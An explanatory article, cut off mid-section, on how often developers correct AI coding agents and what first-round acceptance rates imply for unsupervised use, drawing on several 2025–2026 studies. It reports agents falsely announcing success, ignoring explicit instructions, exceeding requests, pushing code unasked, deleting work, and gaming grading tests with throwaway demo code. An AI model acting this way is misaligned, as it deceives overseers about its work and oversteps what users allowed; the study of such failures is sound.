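# How many rounds of human feedback AI-written code needs, and what that says about using it unsupervised

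## What counts as a round of feedback, and when is AI-written code acceptable?

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits code, runs commands and tests, and continues until it stops or a person steps in. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are examples. In an invented but ordinary session, a developer who maintains an online shop asks an agent for a button that exports the month's orders as a spreadsheet. The agent reads the files that handle orders, edits three of them, then writes and runs a test. The test fails, the agent fixes a misspelled column name, the test passes, and the agent reports that the button works. The developer opens an exported file and sees no orders from the last evening of the month. She tells the agent, which fixes the time zone setting. She looks again and asks it to leave out refunded orders, because the accountant who reads the file wants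 only completed sales. The agent makes the change, and she merges the code (adds it to the project's main version).

A turn is one message from the user and everything the agent does in response, so this session had three turns. Within a turn, the agent works through a loop, which Bolin (2026) describes for OpenAI's product in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. The software sends the conversation so far to the model. The model either requests a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder, or writes a final reply to the user, which ends the turn. After each request, the software runs the command, adds the output to the conversation and queries the model again.

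A correction is a user message that repairs, rejects or redirects the agent's work. A round of feedback is the full cycle in which a person judges the output and says what is wrong or missing, and the agent revises it. The shop developer sent two corrections, so there were two rounds.

Corrections like hers are routine. Users pushed back after roughly 46% of prompts in the Claude Code sessions that Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues collected for *SWE-chat* (2026). This raises the question of what to expect from code that nobody corrects. Researchers also approach that question by measuring how long a task an agent can finish alone (its time horizon). A count of corrections can help answer it only if we know what the corrections were for and what the person making them would have accepted.

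### Four reasons for another prompt

The developer's second message corrected an error, and her third added a requirement she had never stated. She might also have changed her mind and asked for the file by email, or asked for the same button on the customer page. All four requests would appear in a log as another prompt. The first three count as corrections because they redirect work already done, while the second button is new work. Only the first, about the missing evening orders, is plainly the agent's fault. The agent couldn't have known what the accountant wanted, though a careful colleague might have asked, and the developer could change her mind even if the code were flawless.

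*Programming by Chat* (Tang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 74,998 messages that developers sent to AI assistants inside their code editors. The developers usually outlined a task in their first message and added requirements as they saw the assistant's responses.

Users could not have made some requests earlier, even in a very careful opening prompt. In *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) turn recorded sessions into simulated users, language models that play the developer. They break each session into the things the user wanted, the criteria for satisfying each one, and the conditions under which the user raised or dropped it. In 23 of the 58 tasks on which they compared models, the user had at least one request that would come up only in a particular situation, such as when a test result suggested a further change.

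Researchers differ on what counts as a correction. Baumann and colleagues sort responses into corrections, rejections, failure reports, and everything else. Their corrections include missing context, misunderstandings and changed requirements, so "on second thought, skip the tests" counts as one. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) labels a change of mind as neutral if the user shows no displeasure. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (2026) has separate labels for corrections and changes of direction.

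In Bolin's post, a user asks for an architecture diagram, gets one, and replies that it's not bad, "but the diagram is missing the bike shed." Nobody had mentioned a bike shed. *The Verification Horizon* counts an added requirement after a "but" as positive feedback, but under Baumann and colleagues' definition, which includes supplying missing context, it would more likely be a correction.

Applying the labels also introduces errors. Two human annotators using Baumann and colleagues' four labels agreed on 80 of 90 prompts. The model that then labelled the full dataset matched the agreed human labels on 67% of a 100-prompt sample, and on 79% when it only had to distinguish pushback from everything else. The causes of failures are even harder to identify. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to an agent's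 work, and in about 27% of them the log did not show why things had gone wrong.

A published count of corrections includes the user's discoveries and changes of mind, which aren't mistakes by the agent. It also misses any bug that a developer fixes by hand without messaging the agent.

### Self-correction inside a turn

The shop developer never saw the misspelled column name because the agent fixed it after a test failed. This is self-correction, in which the agent revises its code using tests, error messages or its own review, without a human message. An agent can do this many times between human messages. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and found about four turns in a typical session and around ten agent actions per prompt, sometimes more than 100. Baumann and colleagues'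 data give a similar ratio, with 2 million tool calls to 229,000 prompts. Many of those actions are just reading and searching, but a single turn can include dozens of failed attempts and repairs that a count of human messages leaves out.

The agent can fix a mistake this way only if the mistake produces a visible sign, such as the error from a misspelled name. A spreadsheet that includes refunds by mistake doesn't cause a crash. Tang, Chen and colleagues found 1,504 episodes whose resolution was visible in the log. In 91% of them the agent fixed the problem after the developer pushed back, and in 3% it corrected itself. Those figures are weak evidence of how often agents correct themselves in general, because the researchers looked only at problems that a developer had complained about, which excludes mistakes the agent repaired before anyone noticed. Comparing types of problem within the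 sample is more informative. The agent corrected itself in about 20% of episodes involving malformed commands, wrong paths and similar slips, which the command line often exposes at once.

### Acceptance standards

How many rounds of feedback the export button needed depends on the acceptance standard, meaning the test an output must meet to count as done. By the agent's own test, the button was finished after the first turn and needed no feedback. By the developer's stricter standard, it needed two rounds. Six standards are in common use, and code that meets one can still fail the next.

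| Standard | What must be true | How the export button could still fail the next standard |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | The button produces a file | The columns are in the wrong order, and a test checks the order |
| Passes visible tests | Tests that the agent can read and run succeed | None of those tests includes an order from the last evening of the month |
| Passes hidden tests | Tests that the agent never sees succeed | The code duplicates an export function that the shop already has, and a reviewer objects |
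| Merged by a reviewer | A person judges the change and adds it to the project | A colleague replaces it a month later because it is hard to extend |
| Survives later edits | The code is still in the project after others have worked on it | In December the shop has ten times the orders, and the export exhausts the server's memory |
| Causes no trouble in production | Real users depend on it without failures or leaks | |

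Hidden tests are mostly used in benchmarks. Researchers give the agent a request and a copy of a project, then run tests it has never seen on the result. Some tests check the new behavior and fail until the agent has implemented it correctly. Others check that what worked before still works. Hiding the tests matters even for the second kind. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), a study of agents that handle a series of requests on one project, compared runs where the tests for earlier requests were in the project files with runs where they were hidden. Visible tests raised scores by 4 to 5 percentage points for the two models with clean runs of both kinds. The tests helped agents preserve old behavior and also revealed names and conventions that later requests relied on.

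An agent's own tests are a weak guide to whether its code will pass hidden tests. In *FeatureArc* (2026), where agents add features to a project in stages, agents tended to stop once their own tests passed, but only 52.7% of the stages that ended that way also passed the hidden tests for the new feature. Among attempts at the same stage, the hidden pass rate was only slightly higher after a passing self-test (52.9%) than after a failing one (47.9%). In 34 of 60 failed stages that were checked, the first expectation the code failed to meet was written in a specification the agent had received, which suggests that most of these failures did not come from requirements nobody could have guessed.

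Hidden tests can still be wrong. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026), which deals with tests so narrow that they reject working code, cites an OpenAI audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of repair tasks. Of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's older o3 model did not consistently solve, at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. The share across the whole benchmark is presumably lower, because faulty tests make a model more likely to fail. Still, a reviewer could reasonably merge code that a hidden test had rejected, so the table's order holds in general but not in every case.

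In shared projects, code usually reaches a reviewer as a pull request, a proposed change that others can review before it is merged. Reviewers care about things that tests of the requested behavior don't cover. In one pull request to Pydantic, a Python library, the contributor's first version worked as intended but changed a public interface in a way that would have broken other people's programs. The reviewer proposed adding a parameter instead. *SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) turned review comments like this into separate tests and stated each requirement to the agents in words. Of 644 repairs that fixed the reported problem, 221 still broke the reviewer's requirement.

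*Building to the Test* (2026) describes a more troubling way to pass. Researchers asked agents to build a software library and let them check their work against the grading tests. The agents passed the tests by putting code in a throwaway demo, and left the library itself unused or missing.

Survival is hard to interpret. Baumann and colleagues traced how many of the lines an agent wrote ended up in a commit, a saved change to the project. The share was 65.0% in vibe coding sessions, where the agent wrote virtually all of the committed code, and 55.9% where person and agent wrote it together. Either the vibe-coded output was better or users checked it less closely. The security results favor the second explanation. A scanner found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines in vibe-coded commits and 0.15 in jointly written ones, though a third of all the findings came from a single rule about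 automation settings, so the gap in serious flaws could be smaller. A commit also comes early in the life of code. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot tell from its session data whether anyone later used the code or threw it away, which is a common limitation. There is little evidence on the top two standards, though plenty on the lower ones.

### Degrees of supervision

A person can approve each action, review each result, review a sample of results, or review nothing. Claude Code's settings, described in Anthropic's *Permission modes*, cover much of this range. In Manual mode, the agent asks before most file edits, commands and network connections. One mode lets it edit files freely, and the developer reviews the changes afterwards. In auto mode, a second model screens the agent's actions and blocks those that go beyond the request or touch unfamiliar systems. Another mode skips nearly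 all checks.

Claude Code now asks for human approval less often by default. When Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026, the default setting still requested approval for every file write and command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code now start in auto mode, although Anthropic warns that it does not guarantee safety.

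Other arrangements fall in between. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes systems in which the agent runs freely and stops for a person only at a warning sign, such as sensitive data or a step that nobody can undo. *Soei* (2026) proposes five levels. At the lowest level, a person applies every change by hand. At the fourth, the person audits samples, and at the fifth, the agent merges and deploys code within a policy that the person has set.

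Approving actions and reviewing results are separate safeguards, and doing one does not indicate that a developer does the other. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. Careful reading of the final code will not reveal that a command deleted a database along the way, and a model that screens for dangerous commands does not check whether refunds belong in a spreadsheet.

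Unsupervised use means letting an agent's code take effect without a person judging it first. Vibe coding is a looser term, coined by Andrej Karpathy in February 2025 for accepting AI-generated code without reading the changes. People who work this way still run the program and complain when it doesn't work properly. In Baumann and colleagues' data, they pushed back about as often as everyone else.

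Without the developer, the agent in the shop's session would still have fixed the column name, because a test failed. The last evening's orders would have stayed missing unless a test happened to cover them. The refunds would have gone to the accountant, because only the developer knew to remove them, and Claude Code stopped to ask a clarifying question in only about 3% of the turns that Baumann and colleagues recorded.

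## How often do developers correct coding agents in real projects?

In SWE-chat, users push back after nearly half of their prompts, and a typical session contains about two corrections. Roughly a third of the merged pull requests that GitHub's Copilot agent opened in late 2025 had no feedback to the agent and no human edits. These counts come from different people using different agents, and a stricter definition of a correction cuts the SWE-chat rate to about a ninth.

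### Corrections per session

The developers in SWE-chat opted in by installing an open-source tool from the company Entire.io, which saves a transcript of each agent session alongside the code in a public repository. By September 2026, Baumann and colleagues had gathered almost 18,000 sessions and 229,000 prompts from 589 users. About 69% of the sessions used Claude Code, and 16% came from Entire.io's own project. The dataset contains no private company code. It also misses some of the worst failures, because a user who gives up and throws away everything the agent wrote never commits the transcript.

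The 46% pushback rate excludes cases where users stopped the agent mid-turn. Including them raises the share to 50.2%. The pushback rate varied by type of work and reached 74% for user-interface work, where people can see at a glance that something is wrong.

In SWE-chat, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, more often than it stopped to ask them a question (about 3%). Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which draws on the company's own records of Claude Code use, reports that the agent stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. The results may differ partly because SWE-chat appears to count uses of a dedicated question tool, which would miss questions the agent types at the end of its reply.

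The average session has 12.7 prompts (229,000 prompts across 18,000 sessions), and 46% of them, or 5.8, are corrections. Most sessions are shorter, but a small number of very long ones pull up the average. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, whose 20,574 sessions include the first release of SWE-chat, found a median of five user messages per Claude Code session. That is close to the four turns Anthropic found in a typical session in its much larger sample. Among all the paper's sessions with command-line agents, one in twenty had about 59 messages or more.

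Developers usually have nothing to correct in the first prompt of a session, so the corrections come in later prompts, about half of which contain one. A five-prompt session would then contain about two corrections. This estimate assumes that developers correct the agent at the same rate in short sessions as in long ones. The rate may well be lower in short sessions, since sessions that go badly tend to run longer, and in that case two is too high.

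A session also doesn't always cover a whole task. In the editor sessions that Tang, Xu and colleagues studied for *Programming by Chat*, developers opened new chats to clear the assistant's context and then continued the same task. The corrections for one feature can therefore be spread over several sessions, with only a few in each.

The choice of definition makes an even bigger difference. Tang, Chen and colleagues wanted to count only real breakdowns between developer and agent. They had a language model read each whole session and list the episodes in which the developer objected to something. A second pass removed almost half of these because the conversation didn't support them. A dispute that ran over several messages could count as a single episode. With this method, command-line sessions had about 5 breakdowns per 100 user messages, compared with SWE-chat's 46 objections per 100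 prompts. The gap is not explained by entirely different data, since more than two-thirds of those command-line sessions came from SWE-chat. Across all 20,574 sessions, the average was 0.8 breakdowns per session.

So someone could accurately report, from much the same logs, that users object to half of responses or that the average session contains less than one breakdown. The higher figure includes a lot of routine steering. The lower one leaves out anything the researchers couldn't document from the conversation, though people who checked a sample of sessions by hand found that the method had caught most of the episodes.

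Most recorded sessions make some progress despite problems along the way. Baumann and colleagues had a language model score each session from 0 to 100, and 87.5% scored 50 or more. That is a low bar, because under the scoring guide a session in the 50s or 60s has made meaningful progress but has a significant part unfinished or a known defect. The average score was 73.2, excluding abandoned sessions. If those made up a fifth of all sessions and each scored zero, the average would drop to 58.6.

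Users committed 59.4% of the lines that agents wrote. They deleted about 30% before committing, and agents overwrote most of the rest, usually after a user objected. Some of the deleted code may have been scratch work, but users had seldom just moved it elsewhere. In a manual check of 100 deletions, 92 did not reappear in the commit in any form.

SWE-chat counts a session as vibe coding when the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed lines. In a quarter of sessions, a person wrote all the committed lines and used the agent for help such as explaining code or debugging.

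| Who wrote the committed code | Share of sessions | Agent's lines that survived | New vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines | Vulnerabilities fixed per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person only | 25.0% | – | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Person and agent | 33.9% | 55.9% | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Agent (vibe coding) | 41.1% | 65.0% | 0.47 | 0.08 |

These counts come from Semgrep, a program that compares code with known patterns of weakness. It flagged problems including places where an attacker could slip commands into a database query or the operating system. Semgrep can raise false alarms and miss flaws specific to one application. People who vibe code may also choose different kinds of projects, so the table doesn't prove that reading the code more closely would have removed the difference. Vibe coders object as often as other users do, but this offers little protection against security flaws, because people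 mostly complain about what they notice when they run a program, and a missing security check rarely shows up that way.

### What the corrections are about

Tang, Chen and colleagues sorted their 16,118 episodes into seven main forms. They separated assistants inside code editors from command-line agents, which tend to get larger tasks. An episode could take more than one form, so the columns total more than 100%.

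| What the agent did | Example | Editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | Turned a small database change into a full migration | 32% | 49% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | Built infinite scrolling when asked for pages | 28% | 24% |
| Misreported its own work | Announced that a feature worked when it still failed | 20% | 27% |
| Wrote faulty code | Broke the build or an existing test | 23% | 8% |
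| Misdiagnosed the project | Blamed the cache for a fault in one file | 13% | 9% |
| Went beyond the request | Edited code when the developer had only asked a question | 12% | 8% |
| Botched a command | Used the wrong path | 2% | 4% |

Faulty code appears in only 8% of the command-line episodes. Developers objected far more often because the agent had ignored a rule they gave it or had announced success too early. The true share of faulty code is probably higher, since developers can fix a small bug themselves without mentioning it. Even so, the table suggests that better programming alone would not prevent most of these complaints.

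The agent is at fault more often than the developer. In 36% of episodes the agent failed to follow an instruction it had clearly received, and in 11% it acted before looking at enough of the project. An ambiguous or incomplete instruction contributed to 15%. These judgments are shaky, because two human annotators agreed on the causes for only 65% of a sample.

Users seem to rarely change their minds outright about what they want. Baumann and colleagues classified users by their dominant behavior in a session, and those who kept changing the goal accounted for 4.6% of vibe coding sessions and 8.0% of other sessions. The most common type was the "expert nitpicker," who has a stable goal and makes precise corrections.

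Interruptions are a poorer guide to mistakes because users also stop agents for other reasons. Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 5% the requirements had changed. Some users had no complaint and stopped the agent because they already had what they needed (7%) or wanted to take the next step themselves (7%).

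Much of the steering in editor sessions looks like ordinary design work, with developers adding requirements as they see results. Tang, Xu and colleagues found that change requests and bug reports tended to come in runs. Developers often pasted an error message or described a symptom and left the diagnosis to the assistant, so one bug could take several messages to resolve.

Most people in that sample were building something small and new. Two-thirds of the repositories had a single contributor, and the median repository had 15 commits over four active days. Someone working alone on a new project can decide what it should do while building it. In an established project with a written description of each task, I expect less of this refinement and more objections about how new code fits with existing code, but I can't confirm that from the editor data.

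Tang, Chen and colleagues classified 90.5% of breakdowns as having only wasted the developer's time and reduced their trust in the agent. Another 8.4% did damage that was easy to reverse, such as a broken build. Only 11 breakdowns did damage that was hard to undo. In one, an agent rewrote a project's version history and deleted unsaved work. These figures describe agents with a developer in the conversation, who could often step in before a mistake spread. In command-line sessions, where agents also deploy software and call outside services, a larger share of the damage extended beyond the code.

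### Corrections per feature and per pull request

*Building a Process-Modeling Tool using Agentic AI* (Amyot, 2026) describes the ten-week development of PM4Py-UCM, a program that turns records of events, such as the steps in a hospital's procedures, into process diagrams. Claude Code wrote nearly all of the program. After discarding duplicates and technical interruptions, Amyot had 317 of his own messages to classify.

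Of these messages, 57 (18%) corrected a mistake by the agent, and only three (about 1%) corrected the developer's own mistake. Another count found 47 messages that asked for new features, which works out to 1.2 corrections of the agent per feature request. There were nearly three such corrections for each of the project's 20 releases. Requests to fix something, a broader category than corrections, outnumbered feature requests by 2.3 to 1.

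The share of messages that corrected the agent varied widely by task. Five of the six messages about exporting files to another program corrected it, as did 16 of the 38 about making the diagrams executable. None of the 21 messages about releases or the 15 about documentation did.

In each of the hard cases, errors could pass unnoticed. For example, a diagram with a wrong condition opens normally but runs the wrong scenario. Amyot could spot such errors because he has worked on this kind of modeling for three decades and helped standardize the notation. A less expert user might have sent fewer corrections and ended up with a worse program, which is one reason to be careful about judging reliability by the number of corrections.

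Amyot's 18% figure is uncertain. A language model assigned the labels, and Amyot, who was both the developer and the analyst, checked a sample of them. Some of the "agent mistakes" may have resulted from vague requests. The count of his own mistakes is certainly too low, because he sometimes went back and edited a faulty prompt, which removed it from the record. The record also omits any code he changed by hand.

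A developer who writes on techtrenches.dev reports a somewhat higher count of 32 corrections across 17 pull requests, an average of 1.9 each. The problems ranged from a wrong button color to an agent twice pushing code to the shared repository without asking. The count excludes problems found before the agent wrote the code, such as the 12 found while reviewing the plan for one feature. AI reviewers caught some of the coding errors, including one that would have let any user write in anyone else's chat, so 32 corrections don't necessarily mean 32 messages from a person.

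Larger samples come from public pull requests, where much of the feedback is publicly visible. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (Sohail, Kurmantayev and colleagues, 2026) examined 7,581 pull requests that developers had assigned to Copilot's cloud agent between August and November 2025. All came from projects with at least 100 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks. The researchers counted a round each time someone addressed feedback to the agent and it resumed work. They found no such rounds in 58% of the pull requests. The rest had a median of two rounds and a maximum of 25. The average across the whole sample was 1.2.

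A pull request without feedback is not necessarily a success. Maintainers merged only 62% of them, and 38% of those merged contained additional commits by a developer, who evidently found it easier to make the change than to ask for it. The other 1,690 or so merged pull requests, which went in as the agent had left them, make up 32% of all merged pull requests and 22% of the full sample. The 22% is a first-round acceptance rate, the share of tasks whose first output is accepted without correction.

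Pull requests that received feedback were more likely to be merged, at 78%. The feedback presumably helped, but developers also have little reason to spend time on a pull request that looks hopeless. On average, the agent took 41 steps in its first attempt and about 20 in response to each round of feedback.

Sohail and colleagues also read 20 of the pull requests closely and found 36 requests. Of these, 12 pointed out a failure or misunderstanding by the agent, eight added a requirement missing from the original task description, and eight suggested a different design. The rest were mostly housekeeping.

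Their examples show why even the 22% may overstate how well the agent does. The two pull requests they read that were merged unchanged both fixed typos. In another project, a developer went through nine rounds, closed the pull request and assigned the same task to Copilot again. The second attempt was merged after six more rounds. Counting rounds per pull request splits this task's fifteen rounds into nine and six.

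A second study found much less human correction. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) manually inspected 364 merged pull requests from five coding agents. They saw no feedback loop and no commits by reviewers in 79% of them. Reviewers had clearly contributed to 15%, half of the time through feedback and half through their own commits. The remaining cases were unclear.

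The 79% depends heavily on which agents are in the sample. OpenAI's Codex supplied almost half of the pull requests, and 165 of its 167 showed no sign of revision. For Copilot, the figure was 11 of 49, or 22%, which is below the 32% of merged pull requests in Sohail and colleagues' larger sample. This gap doesn't show that Codex was several times better. Peralta and colleagues point out that projects differ in how strictly they review. A developer can also correct an agent's work in private and open the pull request only when the code is ready, so the public record omits those corrections. Some pull requests may also show no revisions because nobody reviewed them carefully.

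Rejection is also an unreliable sign that the agent failed. Peralta and colleagues inspected 353 rejected pull requests and found a clear failure by the agent in 36%. Another 31% ended for reasons such as duplicated work or inactivity, and the rest had no visible explanation.

Reviewers also ask for changes to code written by people. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) compared 567 Claude Code pull requests with human ones. Maintainers merged 83.8% of the agent's pull requests and 91.0% of the human ones, and when a pull request needed revision, the amount of change was similar for both. A round or two of feedback is normal in software development, so it is more useful to compare an agent's pull request with a colleague's than with perfect code.

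### Is the number falling?

Developers at Anthropic corrected coding agents less often as 2025 went on. For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (2025), the company surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 and analyzed internal Claude Code sessions. Between February and August, people sent fewer messages per session, while the agent's longest run of consecutive actions rose from about 10 to 21. The tasks also became somewhat harder. According to a later Anthropic study, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, and the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

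This is the best evidence that people need to step in less, because the work was not getting easier. But it comes from the company that makes the product, whose staff know the tool unusually well, and Claude judged which tasks were hard and which had succeeded. Some of the interventions may also not have been corrections.

Public data from 2026 are less encouraging. In SWE-chat, users pushed back at roughly the same rate from January to September, while vibe coding grew from under 20% of sessions to more than half. The share of agent-written code that users committed rose from 44.3% in the April release to 59.4% in September. But over the same period, the number of repositories more than tripled and Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% to 69%, so the gain may come from a different mix of users and agents.

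Tang, Chen and colleagues found that breakdowns per message declined between February 2025 and April 2026. Some of the decline could come from the growing use of command-line agents, whose sessions have fewer than half as many breakdowns per message as editor sessions. The share of complaints about faulty code and wrong diagnoses also shrank, while the share about agents breaking instructions and falsely reporting success grew.

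In Anthropic's study of about 400,000 sessions, the share devoted to fixing broken code fell from 33% in October 2025 to 19% in April 2026. This is an indirect sign of progress, but people presumably broke some of that code, and the users and their projects were changing too.

Trends in correction rates are hard to interpret because people supervise a tool differently once they know it. In Anthropic's data, newcomers to Claude Code let it act without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with 750 sessions of experience. Yet experienced users also interrupted it more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. Newcomers more often approved each action in advance, so they could object before anything happened, while experienced users let the agent run and stopped it when they saw a problem. Experienced users may also have been attempting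 harder work. A rising interruption rate in this group therefore doesn't show that the agent was getting worse.

In Anthropic's larger sample, a typical prompt from a novice in the subject also led to fewer actions by the agent, about five, compared with about 12 for an expert. An expert who objects to half of the agent's responses may therefore still get more work done per objection than a novice who objects as often.

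A flat rate of corrections per prompt could hide improvement in the same way. Suppose a feature took ten prompts in January, five of them corrections, and a similar one took four prompts in September, two of them corrections. The rate would be 50% in both months, even though the developer made less than half as many corrections in September. It is unclear whether this happened in SWE-chat. The median turn took about as long throughout the period, which doesn't suggest that each prompt covered more work, although a faster agent could do more in the same time.

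## What does the number of corrections say about reliability?

Suppose a team reviews everything its coding agent writes and finds that a task takes two attempts on average, the original and one revision. If the team stopped reviewing, it would use every first attempt unrevised, so it needs to know how often first attempts are good enough. The first-round acceptance rate comes closest to measuring that, and the average number of attempts is a poor guide to it.

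### One average, many acceptance rates

In the simplest model, every attempt has the same chance q of being accepted, regardless of earlier attempts. A task that takes n attempts has n − 1 rejections followed by one acceptance, which has probability (1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹ × q. The number of attempts therefore follows a geometric distribution, like the number of coin tosses needed to get heads, and its average is 1/q. Under this model, an average of two attempts means q is 0.5, so half of all first attempts are accepted.

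The same average number of attempts per task can come with very different first-round acceptance rates. If 90% of tasks pass at once and the other 10% take 11 attempts each, the average is two (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 11) and the first-round acceptance rate is 90%. The average is also two if the developer asks for exactly one change on every task, but then no first attempt passes.

| Pattern of attempts | Average attempts | First-round acceptance rate |
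|---|---|---|
| Every task takes exactly two | 2 | 0% |
| Every attempt has a 50% chance | 2 | 50% |
| 90% of tasks take one, 10% take 11 | 2 | 90% |

An average close to one is more informative. Any task that fails the first time takes at least two attempts, so if the average is 1.2, at least 80% of tasks must have passed on the first attempt. An average of two is compatible with any first-attempt pass rate below 100%.

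The Copilot pull requests that Sohail and colleagues studied averaged 1.2 rounds of feedback, or 2.2 attempts. Under the geometric model, that average would imply a 45% chance of acceptance on the first attempt. The actual rate was 22%, because maintainers closed many pull requests without giving feedback and edited others themselves.

The model also treats attempts as independent, but failures cluster. Tang, Chen and colleagues compared consecutive sessions in the same project. After a session with at least one breakdown, the chance of a breakdown in the next was 52%, compared with 34% after a session without one. Some projects are presumably harder for agents than others, and some problems recur until someone fixes the cause. A team-wide average would then understate reliability on some projects and overstate it on others.

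### Reviewers who make mistakes

Even the first-round acceptance rate only records what a reviewer decided. Let g be the share of first outputs that are good, d the share of bad outputs that the reviewer catches, and f the share of good outputs that the reviewer wrongly rejects. The reviewer miss rate, the share of bad outputs that get through, is 1 − d. The observed acceptance rate a combines the good outputs that pass with the bad ones that slip by:

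a = g(1 − f) + (1 − g)(1 − d) = (1 − d) + g(d − f)

If g = 0.7, d = 0.8 and f = 0.1, then in 1,000 tasks the reviewer accepts 630 of the 700 good outputs and 60 of the 300 bad ones. The acceptance rate a is therefore 0.69, and about 9% of the accepted outputs are bad. The acceptance rate is close to the true 70% only because the 70 good outputs rejected nearly cancel out the 60 bad ones accepted. Without review, 30% of the code taking effect would be bad.

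But the team sees only the 69%, and a much worse agent could produce the same figure. If only 30% of outputs were good and the reviewer caught just 40% of the bad ones, the reviewer would accept 270 good outputs and 420 bad ones, again 690 in total, and 61% of the accepted code would be bad. If a reviewer were as likely to reject good code as bad code (d = f), the acceptance rate would be the same however good the agent was.

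Some AI reviewers are about that weak on difficult cases. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026), three Claude 5.5 models reviewed 90 agent-written changes to Django, a web framework. All 90 had passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, but 55 were wrong according to stronger tests and a recheck of the labels. Each model reviewed every change at three effort settings. Across the 810 reviews, the models caught 41% of the wrong changes and rejected 9% of the correct ones. Even the best setting let through 45% of the wrong changes.

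This was a deliberately hard test, because every wrong change had already passed one set of tests. For 32 of the 55, the task description may not have required the behavior that the stronger tests checked. Still, such changes are common. Shen and colleagues found that about 17% of the agents' Django changes that pass the ordinary tests fail the stronger ones. If an AI reviewer screened those changes with the experiment's average catch and false-alarm rates, about 11% of the changes it accepted would still be wrong.

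*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) reports better results on bugs from real pull requests. The best AI reviewer, Claude Opus 5, listed 71.9% of the known bugs among its top five findings. It found 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught before merging and 64.2% of those discovered only afterwards. Bugs that people miss are evidently harder for the AI too, so adding an AI reviewer to a human one gives less protection than it would if their mistakes were unrelated. The benchmark can't show what share of bugs human reviewers miss, because its designers chose equal numbers of caught and missed ones.

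How much a human reviewer catches depends on how closely they look. Earlier research cited by Wu and colleagues found that developers struggle to review unfamiliar agent-written code and sometimes take passing tests as evidence that it is correct. A reviewer who relies on the tests in this way has a d of zero for any bug they miss. Attention can also fade, at least when people approve commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a company study in which paid testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

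### Corrections without errors, and errors without corrections

Some corrections make an agent look worse than it is. A reviewer who dislikes the agent's variable names might send back every first output even though all the code works.

Corrections that add a requirement nobody had stated should sometimes count too. The shop developer's agent couldn't have known about the refunds, but its first spreadsheet would still have been the wrong file to send to the accountant. A team should ignore such corrections when judging the agent's skill, but count the ones the code needed when predicting what would happen without supervision.

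Errors that nobody mentions make an agent look better than it is. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had a language model look for failures in 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. It found them in 63% of the conversations. In 79% of the failed conversations, the user gave no overt sign that anything had gone wrong, and the failure was plainly visible in only 12%. For example, ChatGPT confidently gave a wrong answer that the user accepted, or it answered a slightly different question from the one asked.

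The 79% figure is probably too high for coding. Most of the conversations had only one user message, so they couldn't include a complaint about the answer. In longer conversations, 50% of failures were invisible. Among the ten most common subjects, software development also had the strongest association with visible failure, which makes sense because users can run the code. Potts and Sudhof then had newer models answer 2,000 of the single-message prompts. The failure rate dropped from 42% to under 10%, and most of the remaining failures were still invisible. But no users saw the new answers, so this doesn't show whether they would have noticed the failures.

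Coding agents can also hide a failure by reporting success. Tang, Chen and colleagues counted only the false reports that a developer noticed and objected to, so the ones developers believed are missing from the data.

Abandoned tasks also distort the average number of attempts. They have to be left out of it, because nobody knows how many more attempts they would have needed. Suppose a developer starts 100 tasks. The agent gets 40 right on the first attempt and 40 on the third, and the developer gives up on the other 20. The finished tasks average two attempts, and half of them passed the first time, but only 40% of all the tasks started did. The first-round acceptance rate avoids this problem if abandoned tasks stay in the denominator, since their first outputs clearly weren't accepted.

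An average based only on finished tasks would leave out a larger share of novices' failures than of other users', because novices give up more often when something goes wrong. In Anthropic's study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, novices abandoned 19% of their sessions that ran into trouble, such as failed tests or a frustrated user, without any code written. The figure for everyone else was 5–7%.

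People also hand over harder work as models improve. In the same study, the average task's estimated value, based on freelance marketplace prices for similar work, rose by 27% between October 2025 and April 2026. Price is only a rough measure of difficulty, but a shift toward harder tasks can lower the overall acceptance rate even as an agent improves. Suppose an agent's first-round acceptance rate rises from 90% to 95% on easy tasks and from 40% to 60% on hard ones. If hard tasks grow from 20% to 60% of the work over the same period, the overall rate falls from 80% to 74%.

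The mix of tasks matters just as much when a team decides what to leave unsupervised. A team that wants to stop reviewing routine library updates should look at the acceptance rate for those updates. An average that includes new payment features would help little, particularly since agents succeed less often on longer tasks.

### Why experts correct more

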